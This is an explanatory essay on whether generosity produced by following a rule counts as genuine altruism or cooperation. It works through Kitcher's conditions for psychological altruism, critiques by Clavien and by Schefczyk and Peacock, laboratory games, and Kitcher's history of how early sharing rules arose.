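# Whether behaviour produced by following a rule counts as genuine altruism or cooperation

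## What is the difference between doing the right thing and having the right motive?

Altruism most commonly means helping someone else for that person's own sake, but people also use the word for any conduct that benefits others. "Cooperation" can likewise mean either a pattern of behaviour or the intentions behind it. Philosophers, biologists, psychologists and economists have not all meant the same thing by calling generous conduct altruistic. The ambiguity causes little trouble when an agent both helps others and means to help them, but it matters when the agent behaves generously because of a rule, either one it accepts or one its teachers have drilled into it.

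Suppose four agents each have ten dollars and give five to a stranger. The carer wants the stranger to be better off. The investor expects the stranger to pay her back later with more than she gave. The principled sharer feels little for the stranger but believes that equal sharing is right. The trained agent, which could be a person drilled since childhood or a machine, divides the money equally because its trainers taught it to, and has no further motive. The stranger ends up five dollars richer in every case, and a bystander who saw only the money change hands could not tell the four agents apart.

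### Three senses of altruism

In *Varieties of Altruism* (2010), the philosopher Philip Kitcher distinguishes three senses of the word. Biological altruism is behaviour that raises another organism's expected reproductive success while lowering the actor's own. Evolutionary biologists use the word in this sense, which doesn't require a mind. Most honeybee workers never reproduce and spend their lives rearing the queen's offspring, so they are biological altruists regardless of their mental states. Slime moulds, which have no nervous system, can also qualify.

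Psychological altruism is the sense that concerns most philosophers and many psychologists. The agent acts on a desire that responds to what she thinks another wants, and that desire is not a means to ends she already had. In *Précis of The Ethical Project*, Kitcher (2012) describes the psychological altruist as an animal that modifies its wishes, emotions and intentions when it perceives those of others, and he develops this idea into a test with four conditions. Behavioural altruism is conduct that looks from outside like psychological altruism, whatever produces it. Experimental economists and evolutionary anthropologists often use a version of this sense.

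Clavien and Chapuisat (2013), in *Altruism across disciplines*, surveyed the literature and found four senses of altruism, one more than Kitcher. Their "reproductive altruism" is the same as Kitcher's biological altruism. They add "preference altruism", which covers anyone who acts on a preference for improving others' welfare at some cost to herself, whatever the source of that preference. Their example is a person who gives up luxuries and sends the money to charity. If she does it for the warm glow, or to improve her chances of Paradise, she still has the preference, so she is a preference altruist but not a psychological one.

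Writers easily switch between these senses. Clavien and Chapuisat quote an article by the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher that defines altruism by behaviour, as costly acts that confer economic benefits on others, and then on the same page attributes people's conduct to their "altruistic motives". An act can fit the behavioural definition without any altruistic motive. Someone who pays to punish a cheat, and has nothing to gain by it, may benefit others because the cheat may behave better next time, but her motive may be revenge.

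The economists cared less about motive because many of them were arguing against the crude view that people pursue only their own pleasure and money. To refute that view, they only had to show that people give money away when they will get nothing back. The trained agent would be as good a counterexample as the carer, but this would not show that the two are alike in any way that a philosopher, or the stranger, would care about.

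Which of the four sharers count as altruists depends on the sense of the word. We can't apply the biological sense, because we don't know how giving away five dollars affects anyone's number of descendants. For behavioural altruism, Clavien and Chapuisat require a cost to the agent that she has no foreseeable way to recover, which excludes only the investor. On Kitcher's looser wording, even the investor looks like an altruist, at least to an observer who does not know about the repayment. Only the carer is clearly a psychological altruist.

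Ordinary usage leans towards the psychological sense. In *Altruism as a Thick Concept*, Schefczyk and Peacock (2010) argue that the behavioural definition does not match how people use the word and that a psychological one does better, though they think both leave out the evaluation it carries. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* points out that people will call a mother bear altruistic for risking her life to protect her cubs, without supposing that she acts for their sake. The same entry says that altruism need not involve sacrifice. A man who is too ill to use his theatre ticket and rings the box office so that somebody else can have the seat acts altruistically and loses nothing.

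### Ultimate and instrumental desires

The carer and the investor both want the stranger to have the five dollars. Philosophers explain how they differ by distinguishing instrumental desires, which are for something as a means, from ultimate desires, which are for something for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of a woman who wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street. Together, the desire and the belief produce an instrumental desire to go to Main Street, which would vanish if she learned that the bar had closed. Some of her desires must be ultimate, because if she wanted everything only as a means to something else, her reasons would run in a circle or go back for ever.

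The investor's reasoning has the same form as the coffee drinker's. She wants more money and believes that the stranger will repay a gift with interest, so she wants the stranger to have five dollars. If she lost that belief, she would lose the desire too. The carer's desire for the stranger's good does not depend on any such belief.

Psychological egoism holds that every ultimate desire is for one's own benefit. The usual opposing view holds only that some ultimate desires are for the benefit of others, so a single such desire would refute egoism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* notes that both views could be false, because people can want things unrelated to anyone's welfare. Its example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a madman whose ultimate desire is that someone hold a chimpanzees' tea party in the cathedral.

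Suppose the principled sharer ultimately wants to do her duty. That is not a desire for her own benefit, and it is not obviously a desire for the stranger's either, so her motive may be neither egoistic nor altruistic. Similarly, someone who returns a borrowed book on the agreed day because he promised to has a moral motive, but it differs from that of a person who gives a friend a book because the friend will enjoy it.

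The trained agent is harder to classify because its description mentions no desire beyond whatever its training produced. Perhaps it "wants" to divide equally in the weak sense that it reliably does so, but it isn't described as having any desire about the stranger.

### The argument that everyone is selfish

One familiar argument would make these distinctions pointless. Whenever I act intentionally, I act on a desire of mine, so I am always trying to get what I want, and anyone who always does that is selfish. By this argument, the carer is no less selfish than the investor, because she wanted the stranger to be better off and got what she wanted.

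In *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), the English clergyman Joseph Butler answers the argument that people act only from self-love. He grants that if we call every affection self-love because it belongs to the person who has it, then "no creature whatever can possibly act but merely from self-love". But this is only a decision about words, and an inconvenient one, because we would still need to distinguish a man who coolly calculates his own advantage from a man who knowingly ruins himself to save a friend or destroy an enemy. Both men act on their own inclinations, but the first man's inclination aims at his own happiness, while the second's aims at what happens to somebody else.

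Feinberg (1978) argues in *Psychological Egoism* that the egoist makes a logical mistake. "Every voluntary action is prompted by a motive of the agent's own" is true by definition, but "Every voluntary action is prompted by a selfish motive" is a claim about what human beings are like. A tautology cannot establish such a claim, so the egoist needs evidence and has offered none. Whether a motive is selfish depends on its aim, not on whose motive it is.

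The egoist can still argue that the carer feels good after giving, so perhaps she gave for the sake of that feeling. Butler replies that the pleasure depends on a prior desire for the thing itself. We enjoy eating food but not swallowing a stone because we have an appetite only for food. Feinberg applies this to a story about Abraham Lincoln, who supposedly stopped a coach to pull some piglets out of the mud and then explained that he had done it for his own peace of mind. Feinberg asks why leaving the piglets would have disturbed Lincoln's peace of mind if he had cared nothing for them.

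These replies show that the egoist cannot prove egoism by definition, but they do not show that anyone has ever had an ultimate desire for another person's good. Lincoln might have wanted to avoid guilt, which a person can want without caring about pigs for their own sake. Feinberg concedes that the egoist who appeals to self-deception makes no logical error and merely lacks the evidence for so sweeping a claim. Butler admits in his preface that self-love mixes with other passions, so that a person often cannot tell how much each influenced even his own actions.

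Parents use rewards and punishments to teach children to share, but by Feinberg's standard this does not make the grown child's generosity self-interested, because where a motive came from is separate from what it aims at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal by the philosophers Piccinini and Schulz that gives origins some weight. They hold that an ultimate desire for another's welfare is still altruistic, but only in a "non-classical" way, if the agent has it only because having it was rewarded. On either view, the trained agent would be an altruist of some kind if rewards had left it with an ultimate desire for the stranger's good, but as described it has no such desire.

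### Conforming to a rule and following one

The discussion so far has mainly covered what the trained agent lacks. But it also has some special connection with the rule "divide equally" that the carer does not have, and that connection needs to be described carefully.

An agent's behaviour can fit a rule that played no part in producing it. A toddler who knows nothing about chess may push a bishop along a diagonal. She has conformed to the rule for bishops, but she has not followed it. To follow a rule, an agent must represent it in some way and behave as it requires because of that representation.

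Butler draws a similar distinction between animals and people. Animals, he writes, act "according to certain rules", by which he means the constitution of their bodies and the objects around them. These are rules only in the sense that an observer could write them down. People have instincts that work in the same way, but they also have reflection, or conscience, which approves of some principles of action and disapproves of others. This suggests that judging a rule is a further step beyond following it. An agent might represent a rule and be guided by it without ever asking whether the rule is a good one.

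The carer only conforms to the rule of equal division. She gave five dollars because she thought five dollars would help, and the even split is a coincidence. The investor also only conforms if she picked five dollars as the sum most likely to bring a good return. If she instead adopted equal sharing as a guide to profitable gifts, she would be following the rule, but for the sake of profit. The principled sharer follows the rule and approves of it.

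The description of the trained agent does not settle whether it follows the rule or only conforms to it. Training might have produced a bare habit of handing over five dollars at the sight of ten, with nothing inside the agent that represents equality. In that case the agent only conforms. If training instead produced a representation of the rule that the agent applies to whatever sum it has, the agent follows the rule. It would still differ from the principled sharer, who divides equally because she thinks it right, since an agent can follow a rule without a moral motive for doing so.

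Past behaviour does not always show which kind of agent we have. Suppose the trained agent has split every sum up to one hundred dollars evenly. That record fits the rule "give half", but it fits equally well the rule "give half of anything up to a hundred dollars and nothing of anything larger", as well as many habits that involve no rule at all. These possibilities differ only in how the agent would divide sums it has not yet been given.

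### Two games

Much of the argument about sharing refers to two games that economists and psychologists use in the laboratory. In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one player, the dictator, ten dollars and lets her give any amount of it to a second player, who has no say in the split. In the usual anonymous version, the players never learn each other's identity. A dictator who cared only about how much money she made from the game would give nothing, because she gets nothing back for what she gives.

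Anonymity is supposed to remove the investor's reason for giving, but it may not fully do so. Clavien and Chapuisat note that a choice which costs a player money by the end of a game may come from a general strategy that benefits the player outside the laboratory, where generosity wins friends. Anonymity also doesn't distinguish between the carer, the principled sharer and the trained agent, all of whom might hand over five.

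The prisoner's dilemma has two players who choose at the same time, and in the one-shot version they play once and never meet again. Each chooses to "cooperate" or to "defect". With one common set of payoffs, in dollars, the results are these:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get 3, the other gets 3 | You get 0, the other gets 5 |
| **You defect** | You get 5, the other gets 0 | You get 1, the other gets 1 |

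If the other player cooperates, you earn five dollars by defecting and three by cooperating. If the other player defects, you earn one dollar by defecting and nothing by cooperating. You therefore earn more by defecting whatever the other player does, and the same is true for them. But if both players reason this way, they get one dollar each, when they could have had three each by cooperating.

The payoffs measure only money, not everything the players care about. A player who valued the other player's money exactly as much as her own would compare totals. Cooperating would produce a total of six rather than five if the other player cooperated, and five rather than two if the other defected, so she would cooperate either way and face no dilemma. "Cooperate" here is only the name of a move, and theorists disagree about whether cooperation in a fuller sense requires any particular motive.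 A rule of equal division also doesn't determine which move a player should make, because the players receive equal amounts whether both cooperate or both defect.

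## How does Kitcher decide whether an act is altruistic?

In *Varieties of Altruism*, Kitcher tests for psychological altruism by comparing an agent's actual situation with its solitary counterpart, which is the same except that nothing she does affects the other person. If she wants the same things in both situations, the other person has made no difference to her wants, and she is not acting altruistically. If her wants differ, Kitcher asks how they differ and why.

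Suppose you are hungry and find a pizza that nobody else will ever want. You want to eat all of it. Now suppose another hungry person is in the room, and he can't have any slice you eat. You may still want the whole pizza, or you may want him to have some. In the second case, your desire has moved towards what you think he wants, and you would not have this desire if you were alone.

### The four conditions

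A change of this kind is not enough by itself, because people adjust to one another for many reasons. Kitcher says that an agent acts altruistically towards another person when she meets four conditions:

1. She acts on a desire that differs from the one she would have acted on in the solitary counterpart.
2. Her actual desire is closer to what she thinks the other person wants than her solitary desire would have been.
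3. She has this desire because she perceives what the other person wants.
4. She does not have it because she expects it to get her the things she would have wanted in the solitary counterpart.

The first condition excludes indifference. An indifferent person usually keeps the pizza, but her indifference sometimes benefits others. If she dislikes pizza, she will leave it on the table whether or not anyone else is there, and a hungry man who finds it benefits only because of her tastes. Schefczyk and Peacock give the example of someone who forgets a treasured book on a bus, where a stranger takes it home and enjoys it. The owner had no desire to give the book to anyone, but a purely behavioural definition would count this as altruism because the owner loses something valued and the stranger benefits.

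The second condition excludes cases of spite in which a person changes what he wants because of somebody else, but moves further from what that other person wants. For example, a man who isn't very hungry would eat half a pizza if he were alone, but he forces down the whole thing when he sees that somebody he hates is waiting for the rest.

The third condition excludes caprice. You might suddenly lose your taste for pizza when another person walks in, for reasons unrelated to his hunger, and push most of it across the table. Your new desire suits him only by luck. Kitcher requires that you want him to have the pizza because you saw that he wanted it.

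The fourth condition excludes calculation. If the other person has a bottle of wine, you might offer him half the pizza because you expect him to pour you a glass. You have noticed what he wants and adjusted to it, but only to get wine that you would have liked just as much on your own. The condition still allows you to enjoy sharing, and even to profit from it, as long as the expected profit is not why you wanted to share.

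Many people have both kinds of reason, and it isn't obvious how Kitcher's fourth condition should apply to them. Schefczyk and Peacock discuss a blood donor who wants to help strangers but also wants the free screening that comes with giving blood. They would count the donation as altruistic if the wish to help would have been enough, even if the wish for screening would have been enough too. They also consider a man who will take a week off work both to help a friend abroad with a family quarrel and to enjoy seeing the country, when neither reason alone would have been enough. They still call his trip altruistic, as long as he expects to lose by it overall, but his altruism is weaker the more he needed the prospect of enjoying the country. Kitcher could adopt this idea of degrees without changing his other three conditions.

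None of the four conditions requires a sacrifice. The sick man with the spare theatre ticket can meet all of them, since he rings the box office only because someone else could use his seat. Schefczyk and Peacock disagree with Kitcher and hold that an altruist must reasonably expect to be worse off overall.

The conditions also refer to what the other person wants, which may differ from what is good for them. A father who refuses his daughter a third slice because it would make her sick is acting against her wishes for her sake. Kitcher puts such cases in a separate category, paternalistic altruism, which he treats as a complication of the basic account.

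### The pizza in numbers

Kitcher uses the pizza to show how an altruist might weigh another person's wants against her own. Suppose that you and another person are dividing it, and that the whole pizza is worth 10 to either of you, three quarters is worth 9, half 7, a quarter 1 and nothing 0. Let θ, between 0 and 1, be the weight you put on your own wants, so that the weight on the other person's wants is 1 − θ. You score each division by multiplying the value of each person's share by the weight on that person's wants, then adding the results.

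| What you do | Worth to you | Worth to the other | Your score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it all | 10 | 0 | 10θ |
| Give a quarter | 9 | 1 | 9θ + (1 − θ) = 8θ + 1 |
| Share evenly | 7 | 7 | 7θ + 7(1 − θ) = 7 |

A complete egoist has a θ of 1, so she scores these options at 10, 9 and 7 and keeps the pizza. Someone with a θ of 0.9 cares a little about the other person but still keeps it, because her scores are 9, 8.2 and 7. When θ is 0.6, the scores are 6, 5.8 and 7, and she shares evenly. Anyone with a θ below 0.7 will share evenly, because keeping the pizza scores 10θ and sharing evenly scores 7 whatever θ is.

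Nobody who chooses in this way will give just a quarter. Giving a quarter is better than keeping everything only when θ is below 0.5, and sharing evenly is then better than both. This is because you lose 1 by giving away the first quarter and the other person gains only 1, but you lose 2 by giving away the second and he gains 6.

If you may also give the whole pizza away, the same values set a lower limit on θ for even sharing. Giving it all away scores 10(1 − θ), which is more than 7 when θ is below 0.3, so even sharing is the best choice when θ is between 0.3 and 0.7. A person with a θ of 0.6 counts her own wants 1.5 times as much as the other person's, yet she divides the pizza equally. She does so only because of how much each extra slice is worth to each of them, not because she has a rule of equality or a special liking for equal shares.

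### The altruism profile

A single θ could fully describe a person only if she cared about everyone equally and on every occasion. Kitcher therefore gives each person an altruism profile with five dimensions.

Intensity is the weight she gives to the other person's wants, which is 1 − θ in the pizza example. Range is the set of people to whom she gives any weight. A mother might share with her children and nobody else, so her altruism could be very intense but narrow in range. Scope is the set of contexts in which she responds. An office worker may happily share lunch with a colleague but never share the credit for their work.

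The other two dimensions concern skill. Discernment is how well a person understands what her actions will do to others, and empathetic skill is how well she works out what they want or what trouble they are in. Schefczyk and Peacock describe a person who gives a student a lucky mascot before an examination, sincerely believing it will raise the student's mark. They hesitate to call this altruism because the giver has no good reason to expect the mascot to work. On Kitcher's account, the giver can meet all four conditions and count as an altruist despite her poor discernment, since she sees that the student wants to do well and tries to help for that reason. A host who serves half of a pepperoni pizza to a vegetarian guest may mean just as well but lack empathetic skill.

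The philosopher Allen Buchanan complained that Kitcher had not made clear how responsive an altruist has to be. She might give equal weight to the desires of everyone affected, including herself, or only some weight to everyone's desires. Kitcher (2012), in *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments*, answers that these are two of a vast number of possible profiles. His basic notion is of one agent being altruistic towards one other person in one context, and he does not single out any profile as the true form of altruism.

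So we can't say whether somebody is an altruist without specifying towards whom and in what circumstances. Schefczyk and Peacock mention Oskar Schindler, who apparently lived rather selfishly before he rescued hundreds of Jews from the Nazis. He may have responded to others very little in most contexts and with extraordinary intensity in one, so we don't have to decide whether he was an altruist all along or became a different man.

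### Behavioural altruism

Kitcher defines behavioural altruism by keeping the first two conditions and dropping those on perception and calculation. A behavioural altruist acts differently because others are affected, and in a way that suits them better, but she may do so for any reason. Clavien (2012), in *Kitcher's Revolutionary Reasoning Inversion in Ethics*, quotes the alternatives that Kitcher lists in *The Ethical Project* (2011). The agent may be a psychological altruist, or she may want status, want to feel that she is behaving as society approves, or be calculating her own advantage.

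Kitcher thinks this thinner concept is enough for much of social science. An economist who wants to know how much people will give to a flood appeal, or whether villagers will keep a shared well in repair, needs to know what they reliably do. If half the villagers turn up out of concern for their neighbours and half because they fear gossip, the well still gets repaired. Traditional economic theory works similarly. Clavien explains that when economists describe people as maximising "utility", they mean only that people choose consistently enough for an observer to rank their preferences. The theory does not distinguish between someone who always picks the larger sum of money because they want to be rich and someone who does so because they are following a social rule.

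### The four sharers

The carer is one of the four agents who each gave a stranger half of their ten dollars. In the solitary counterpart there is no stranger to benefit, so we can assume she would have kept all ten. She wants the stranger to have five because she sees that he would like some money, and she expects nothing in return. She therefore meets all four conditions.

The investor also wants the stranger to have five dollars, and she may have thought hard about what he wants, since she is relying on his gratitude. She fails only the condition on calculation, because she expects the gift to bring her more of the money she would have wanted anyway. She is therefore a behavioural altruist but not a psychological one.

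The principled sharer is harder to place. The stranger's presence changes what she wants to do with the money, and it changes it in his favour. She probably passes the condition on calculation too. Her desire to divide the money equally is not a device for getting something that she would have wanted on her own, since in the solitary counterpart there is nobody to divide it with. (It would be different if she shared in order to feel pleased with herself, because she could want that feeling whether or not anyone else was affected.)

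The difficulty is the third condition, on perception. She gives the stranger five dollars because she thinks equal sharing is right, and she might think so however much or little he wanted the money. In that case, his wants did not produce her desire, and she fails the condition. But some principles take account of what people want. If hers is that two people who both want something should have equal shares of it, the principle applies only if she notices that the stranger wants the money. Her perception of his wants is then at least part of the cause of her desire, and Kitcher's wording does not settle whether that is enough. Kitcher recognises that a believer in equal sharing may fail the third condition but pass the fourth, and he leaves such cases open in footnote 11.

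Kitcher does not regard psychological altruism as the only good motive, so an act can fail his test for altruism and still be well motivated. The economist Ken Binmore thought Kitcher placed psychological altruism at the centre of moral motivation, and Kitcher replies that this is a mistake, since people are morally moved in many different ways. He uses a separate term, "normative guidance", for the capacity to give oneself a command and be moved by it. The principled sharer may have this capacity to a high degree and still not be an altruist in his sense.

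The trained agent may not meet even the first condition, which requires it to act on a desire. If a desire is something like a felt want, the description of the agent does not include one, and the other conditions have nothing to apply to. If we use the word more loosely, for any inner state that reliably produces a certain kind of behaviour, we have to ask what the agent would do in the solitary counterpart. An agent with a habit of handing over five dollars at the sight of ten might push five dollars across an empty table. The presence of another person would then make no difference to it, so it would still fail the first condition.

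Suppose, however, that the agent's trainers taught it to divide money only when somebody is there to share it. It now behaves differently because another person is present, so it passes the first condition in the loose sense. The second condition requires its desire to be closer to the wants it attributes to the stranger, and it may attribute none. We know that the stranger would like five dollars, but the agent may register only that a second player is present. In that case, it would also fail the condition on perception. It passes the condition on calculation because it does not calculate anything, and a vending machine that dropped an extra bar of chocolate would pass for the same reason.

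Kitcher's account of behavioural altruism contains a small mismatch. He describes behavioural altruists as people who look from the outside like psychological altruists, and the trained agent clearly fits that description. But if we define behavioural altruism strictly by his first two conditions, the agent may not qualify, because both conditions concern desires and the second also concerns what the agent thinks somebody else wants. The looser description suits social science better, since an economist who watches the agent divide money can't see whether it attributes wants to anyone.

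### Do Kitcher's concepts match those of the disciplines?

Kitcher presents his three kinds of altruism as belonging to different fields of research, but Clavien argues that none of them quite matches what researchers in those fields mean by the term. She worries that readers will take his distinctions as reports of established usage, though she does not think the mismatch makes them useless.

Clavien's clearest example is biological altruism. Suppose one monkey spends an hour grooming another, which later grooms it in return. The first monkey loses something now but gains more later. Biologists call this reciprocal altruism, a term from a 1971 paper by Robert Trivers. Kitcher's definition seems to include it, because he does not say that the loss of reproductive success has to be permanent. Most biologists who work on altruism today follow William Hamilton, who developed the theory of kin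 selection in 1964. They count an animal's offspring at the end of its life, so they don't call help altruistic if the helper eventually makes up the loss. Clavien warns that scholars in the humanities often confuse the two ideas and conclude that biologists deny that animals ever help others at a real loss to themselves. Kitcher concedes the point about his definition and says that his book should have been clearer. His test for psychological altruism is unaffected, because it does not mention reproduction.

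Clavien objects that Kitcher's concept of psychological altruism is much richer than the usual one. Philosophers normally ask only whether the ultimate desire behind an action is directed at another person's good. Kitcher adds degrees of concern, the five dimensions and a role for emotion. Clavien thinks Kitcher's account allows for an emotional form of altruism, which other animals might share, and a more demanding form in which the agent adjusts her desires.

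The best reply is that Kitcher has added to the usual concept without abandoning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* grant that his definitions look different from the standard account, but hold that the differences shrink once we read the accompanying conditions and commentary. His condition on calculation has much the same effect as the usual requirement that the desire be ultimate, since both exclude the investor. His condition on perception departs further from the standard account. A person could have an ultimate desire that everyone be well fed, formed long ago and unaffected by whoever is in front of her. The standard account would count her as an altruist, but it is less clear that Kitcher's would.

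Clavien's point about economics is more serious. Kitcher's behavioural altruism fits the traditional theory, in which preferences only summarise choices. More recent experimental economists often want their models to describe what people have in mind. They credit people who give money away in the laboratory with a taste for fairness, and people who pay to punish cheats with a taste for revenge. This makes it hard to tell whether a researcher is summarising behaviour or making a claim about motives.

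The formulas make the difficulty plain. Clavien compares Kitcher's weighted sum with a model by the psychologist Ulrich Mayr and colleagues (2009), in which the value of an act to a giver is

u = w₁ + βw₂

where w₁ is the giver's own welfare, w₂ is the welfare of the poor and β is how much the giver cares about it. When β is 0, she cares only about herself. Kitcher's weights are supposed to apply to desires, both the agent's own and those that she attributes to the other person, whereas the weight in Mayr's model applies to welfare. But if we assume that people judge the situation correctly and act on their desires, we can write the two formulas in almost the same way. A researcher could therefore fit a value of β to the trained agent's gifts and seem to have measured its concern for others.

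Kitcher accepts that it is often difficult to decide whether human conduct shows psychological altruism. He says this is why he defended its possibility with examples from other animals, where some of the complications are absent. He could also reply that the formula was meant to describe how much weight an altruist gives to another person's wants, not to test whether she is an altruist. It applies once we know that she is responding to those wants and not calculating. The third and fourth conditions separate psychological from behavioural altruism, and neither appears in the formula.

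### Is altruism good by definition?

Schefczyk and Peacock raise a different objection, which applies to descriptive definitions in general, though they do not discuss Kitcher. They argue that altruism is a "thick" concept, one that combines a description with an evaluation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, the label comes from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Cruelty is a standard example, because calling a man cruel both describes how he treats others and condemns him for it.

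Their evidence comes mainly from how people talk. If someone calls a man an altruist because he helped Nazi war criminals escape prosecution, we will usually assume the speaker approves of what he did. If she says she meant only to describe his motives, we may well tell her she has chosen the wrong word. The word's history also favours their view, since the French philosopher Auguste Comte coined "altruisme" in the nineteenth century to name the moral ideal of living for others.

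Schefczyk and Peacock consider three versions of the moral requirement. The weakest says that an altruistic act must be morally permissible. They reject it because of a case in which a man signs a contract that he expects to profit from, circumstances change, and he keeps his word at a loss even though he could have broken it safely. The other party benefits, and Schefczyk and Peacock think that the man meets the descriptive conditions for altruism. But it would be odd to call him altruistic for doing what he was obliged to do. The strongest version says that an altruistic act must be better than duty requires. This would make it impossible, by definition, to say that someone's altruism did less good than something else she might have done, such as finishing a novel. They settle on the middle version, which says that the act must be permissible but not obligatory.

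This requirement has odd results for the four sharers. Suppose you believe that a person who receives ten dollars by luck, with a stranger beside her, has a duty to give him half, while I believe that the money is hers to keep. The carer is then not an altruist by your standards, because she gave the stranger only what she owed him, but she is one by mine, even though what she wanted and did is the same in both cases. If the principled sharer regards equal sharing as a duty, she would have to deny that she is an altruist, much as people who have helped someone may refuse thanks because they were "only doing their duty".

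Schefczyk and Peacock accept that people with different moral outlooks will disagree about which acts are altruistic, but they also allow that the word has a purely descriptive use. They imagine a father who dies saving his own child when he could have saved five others. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good they do, may think the father acted wrongly and still call him an altruist in the descriptive sense. This concession gives Kitcher most of what he needs, because he is trying to say what kind of motive an altruist has. He can agree that people often use the word to praise as well.

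Kitcher also has his own reason for keeping praise out of the definition. He wants to explain how ethics began among creatures who could already respond to one another's wants but had no moral rules. If an act had to be morally permissible to count as altruistic, the explanation would assume the morality it was meant to explain. Buchanan suspected Kitcher of assuming morality from the start in a similar way, through the idea of an altruism failure, in which someone does not adjust to another's evident wants. Kitcher answers that this notion is "not already moralized", because it refers to a lack of response, whether or not the response would have been good. By the same reasoning, the man who hid war criminals out of concern for them can meet all four conditions, however much we condemn what he did.

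## Why does Kitcher think people needed rules as well as altruism?

Kitcher's history of ethics in *The Ethical Project* starts with apes whose altruism is limited. They are altruistic enough to live in groups, but not enough to avoid tension within them. Kitcher argues that our ancestors invented rules to deal with this tension, and that commands to share were among the first.

Kitcher doesn't claim to know that all of this happened. In his replies to critics, he separates "how actually" explanations, for which he thinks the evidence is good enough, from "how possibly" explanations, which only describe a route people could have taken. A possible route still serves his purpose, because he wants to rebut the claim that ethics must have come from divine revelation or a special insight into moral truth.

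### From limited altruism to the first rules

Fossil evidence suggests that our early ancestors lived much as chimpanzees and bonobos do, in groups mixed by age and sex. Kitcher argues that animals need some psychological altruism to live like this. He thinks that concern for offspring spread first to other relatives and then to unrelated animals. He explains the last step with what he calls the Coalition Game. Primates needed allies to compete with rivals, so weak animals survived better if they could respond to an unrelated partner's wants. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, which is set up so that the players keep meeting, the Coalition Game is supposed to explain how primates came to live close together at all. Kitcher also thinks the game is too complicated to work out, so a clever egoist would probably do no better at it than an altruist.

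This altruism is patchy. An ape may ignore a companion's obvious hunger because the companion belongs to a rival alliance, or because the food is too tempting. Kitcher calls these altruism failures. Quarrels follow, and the apes make peace by grooming one another. Kitcher notes in the book that when tension is high, chimpanzees may spend up to six hours a day huddled together, far longer than hygiene requires (quoted in Michael Smith, *Function and Truth in Ethics*, 2016).

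Making peace in this way takes a lot of time and works only face to face, which keeps groups small. Yet by about 7,000 years ago people were assembling in much larger groups, and by 5,000 years ago they had written down rules for living together, which probably extended much older ones. Kitcher infers that small bands had long since begun to agree on rules to prevent quarrels. The early rules most likely told people to share scarce resources and not to start fights, since hunger and violence cause much of the trouble in ape groups and in the hunter-gatherer bands that anthropologists have studied.

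Kitcher also offers a possible history of how a rule of sharing spread beyond the band. If people think that everybody in the band should have enough, they have a reason to divide up the work and store food for hard times. They can then gain more by trading with neighbouring bands, but only if they don't rob or attack the traders. So they extend some of their rules to outsiders, for whom they may feel very little.

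### Normative guidance

Members of a band can agree on a rule and then break it, so they also need to hold themselves to it. This takes normative guidance, which Buchanan describes as a technical-sounding term for rule-following. In its earliest form, normative guidance was a disposition to check oneself before doing things that cause trouble. For example, a hungry man reaches for someone else's meat, remembers the beating he got last time, and tells himself not to take it.

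Sterelny (2012), in *Morality's Dark Past*, quotes a passage in which Kitcher imagines mothers commanding their young to share. At first the young obey because they fear punishment, and obeying keeps them out of fights. Later they remember the command when their mother isn't there, and the memory strengthens their existing disposition to share.

Fear of other people does less to make someone follow rules when nobody is watching. Successful groups therefore added fear of usually unseen beings, such as ancestors, spirits and gods, and then awe and respect for them. They also drew on solidarity with the group, pride in acting as other members did, and the reassurance of mutual warmth. Groups that found effective ways to get their members to comply did better, and their customs spread, whether or not anyone understood the psychology. Kitcher thinks conscience grew out of this mixture of motives.

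### Why Kitcher denies a special ethical point of view

Many philosophers have thought that a properly ethical agent acts from a special point of view, in which she grasps an obligation that overrides whatever else she wants. Kitcher calls this a myth. In his historical account, people drew on one emotion after another to keep rules, and never discovered a single supreme motive. He adds that anyone who values people's ability to keep rules should be glad of this, because several motives that back one another up are more reliable than any one alone.

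If sympathy, pride and fear of punishment would each get a man to share on half of the occasions when he has food to spare, and each works independently of the others, all three will fail together only one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½). He will therefore share seven times out of eight, compared with half the time if he had only one of these motives.

The benefit is smaller if the motives tend to fail together. When the hungry person is a foreigner with no friends in the band, the man may feel no sympathy or solidarity and fear no punishment. Kitcher's argument works best for motives that fail on different occasions, as fear of gossip and fear of an all-seeing god might.

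Kitcher's argument also concerns what makes people keep rules reliably. It gives a society no reason to depend on a pure sense of duty, but it doesn't show that nobody ever acts from one. He bases the claim that nobody does on his history, which explains how people came to keep rules and doesn't mention such a motive.

### Sharing when the altruistic motive is missing

Kitcher says that normative guidance, in its simplest and original form, used commitment to a rule to prevent what would otherwise have been a failure of altruism. In the words Smith quotes, "you obey the command to give weight to the wishes of the other". This implies that a rule matters most where altruism is absent or too weak. The carer would have shared her ten dollars without any rule, but someone who would otherwise have kept the money needs another reason to share. The rule, with the fear or pride attached to it, provides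 that reason.

Kitcher's pizza example can show how a rule could get someone to share even if she cares no more about others than before. A person who puts a weight of 0.9 on her own wants and 0.1 on the other person's scores keeping the pizza at 9 and sharing it evenly at 7, so she keeps it. Suppose her band punishes people who don't share, and her dread of punishment takes 3 points off the score for keeping the pizza. Keeping it now scores 6, so she shares. She still puts only 0.1 on the other person's wants, but she behaves like someone who puts 0.4 on them. Pride in sharing would have the same effect if it added 3 points to the score for sharing.

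Sharing out of fear does not meet Kitcher's conditions for psychological altruism, because she shares to avoid a beating, which she already wanted to avoid. Sharing out of respect for the rule is harder to classify, for the same reasons that the principled sharer was. The wording of the rule matters too. To obey a command to give weight to another person's wishes, she must pay him enough attention to find out what they are, but she can obey a command to divide everything equally without knowing whether he wants his half.

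Kitcher thinks that rules also change people's feelings. He describes a cycle in which rules and stories increase cooperation, cooperation deepens sympathy, and people reflect on the results and make further rules. A child who first shared food with her brother because she was afraid of her mother may come to care about him. But the rule achieves its original purpose as long as he gets his share, even if she shares only out of fear.

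The trained agent does what Kitcher's first rules were meant to make people do. If it acts only from habit, it lacks normative guidance, because it never checks what it is about to do against a command. If it represents the rule and applies it, it comes closer to having that capacity, though without the fear that originally drove it. It also has no second motive, whereas the people in Kitcher's history might share out of pride or sympathy when fear wasn't enough to make them.

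### Could people cooperate without agreeing on rules?

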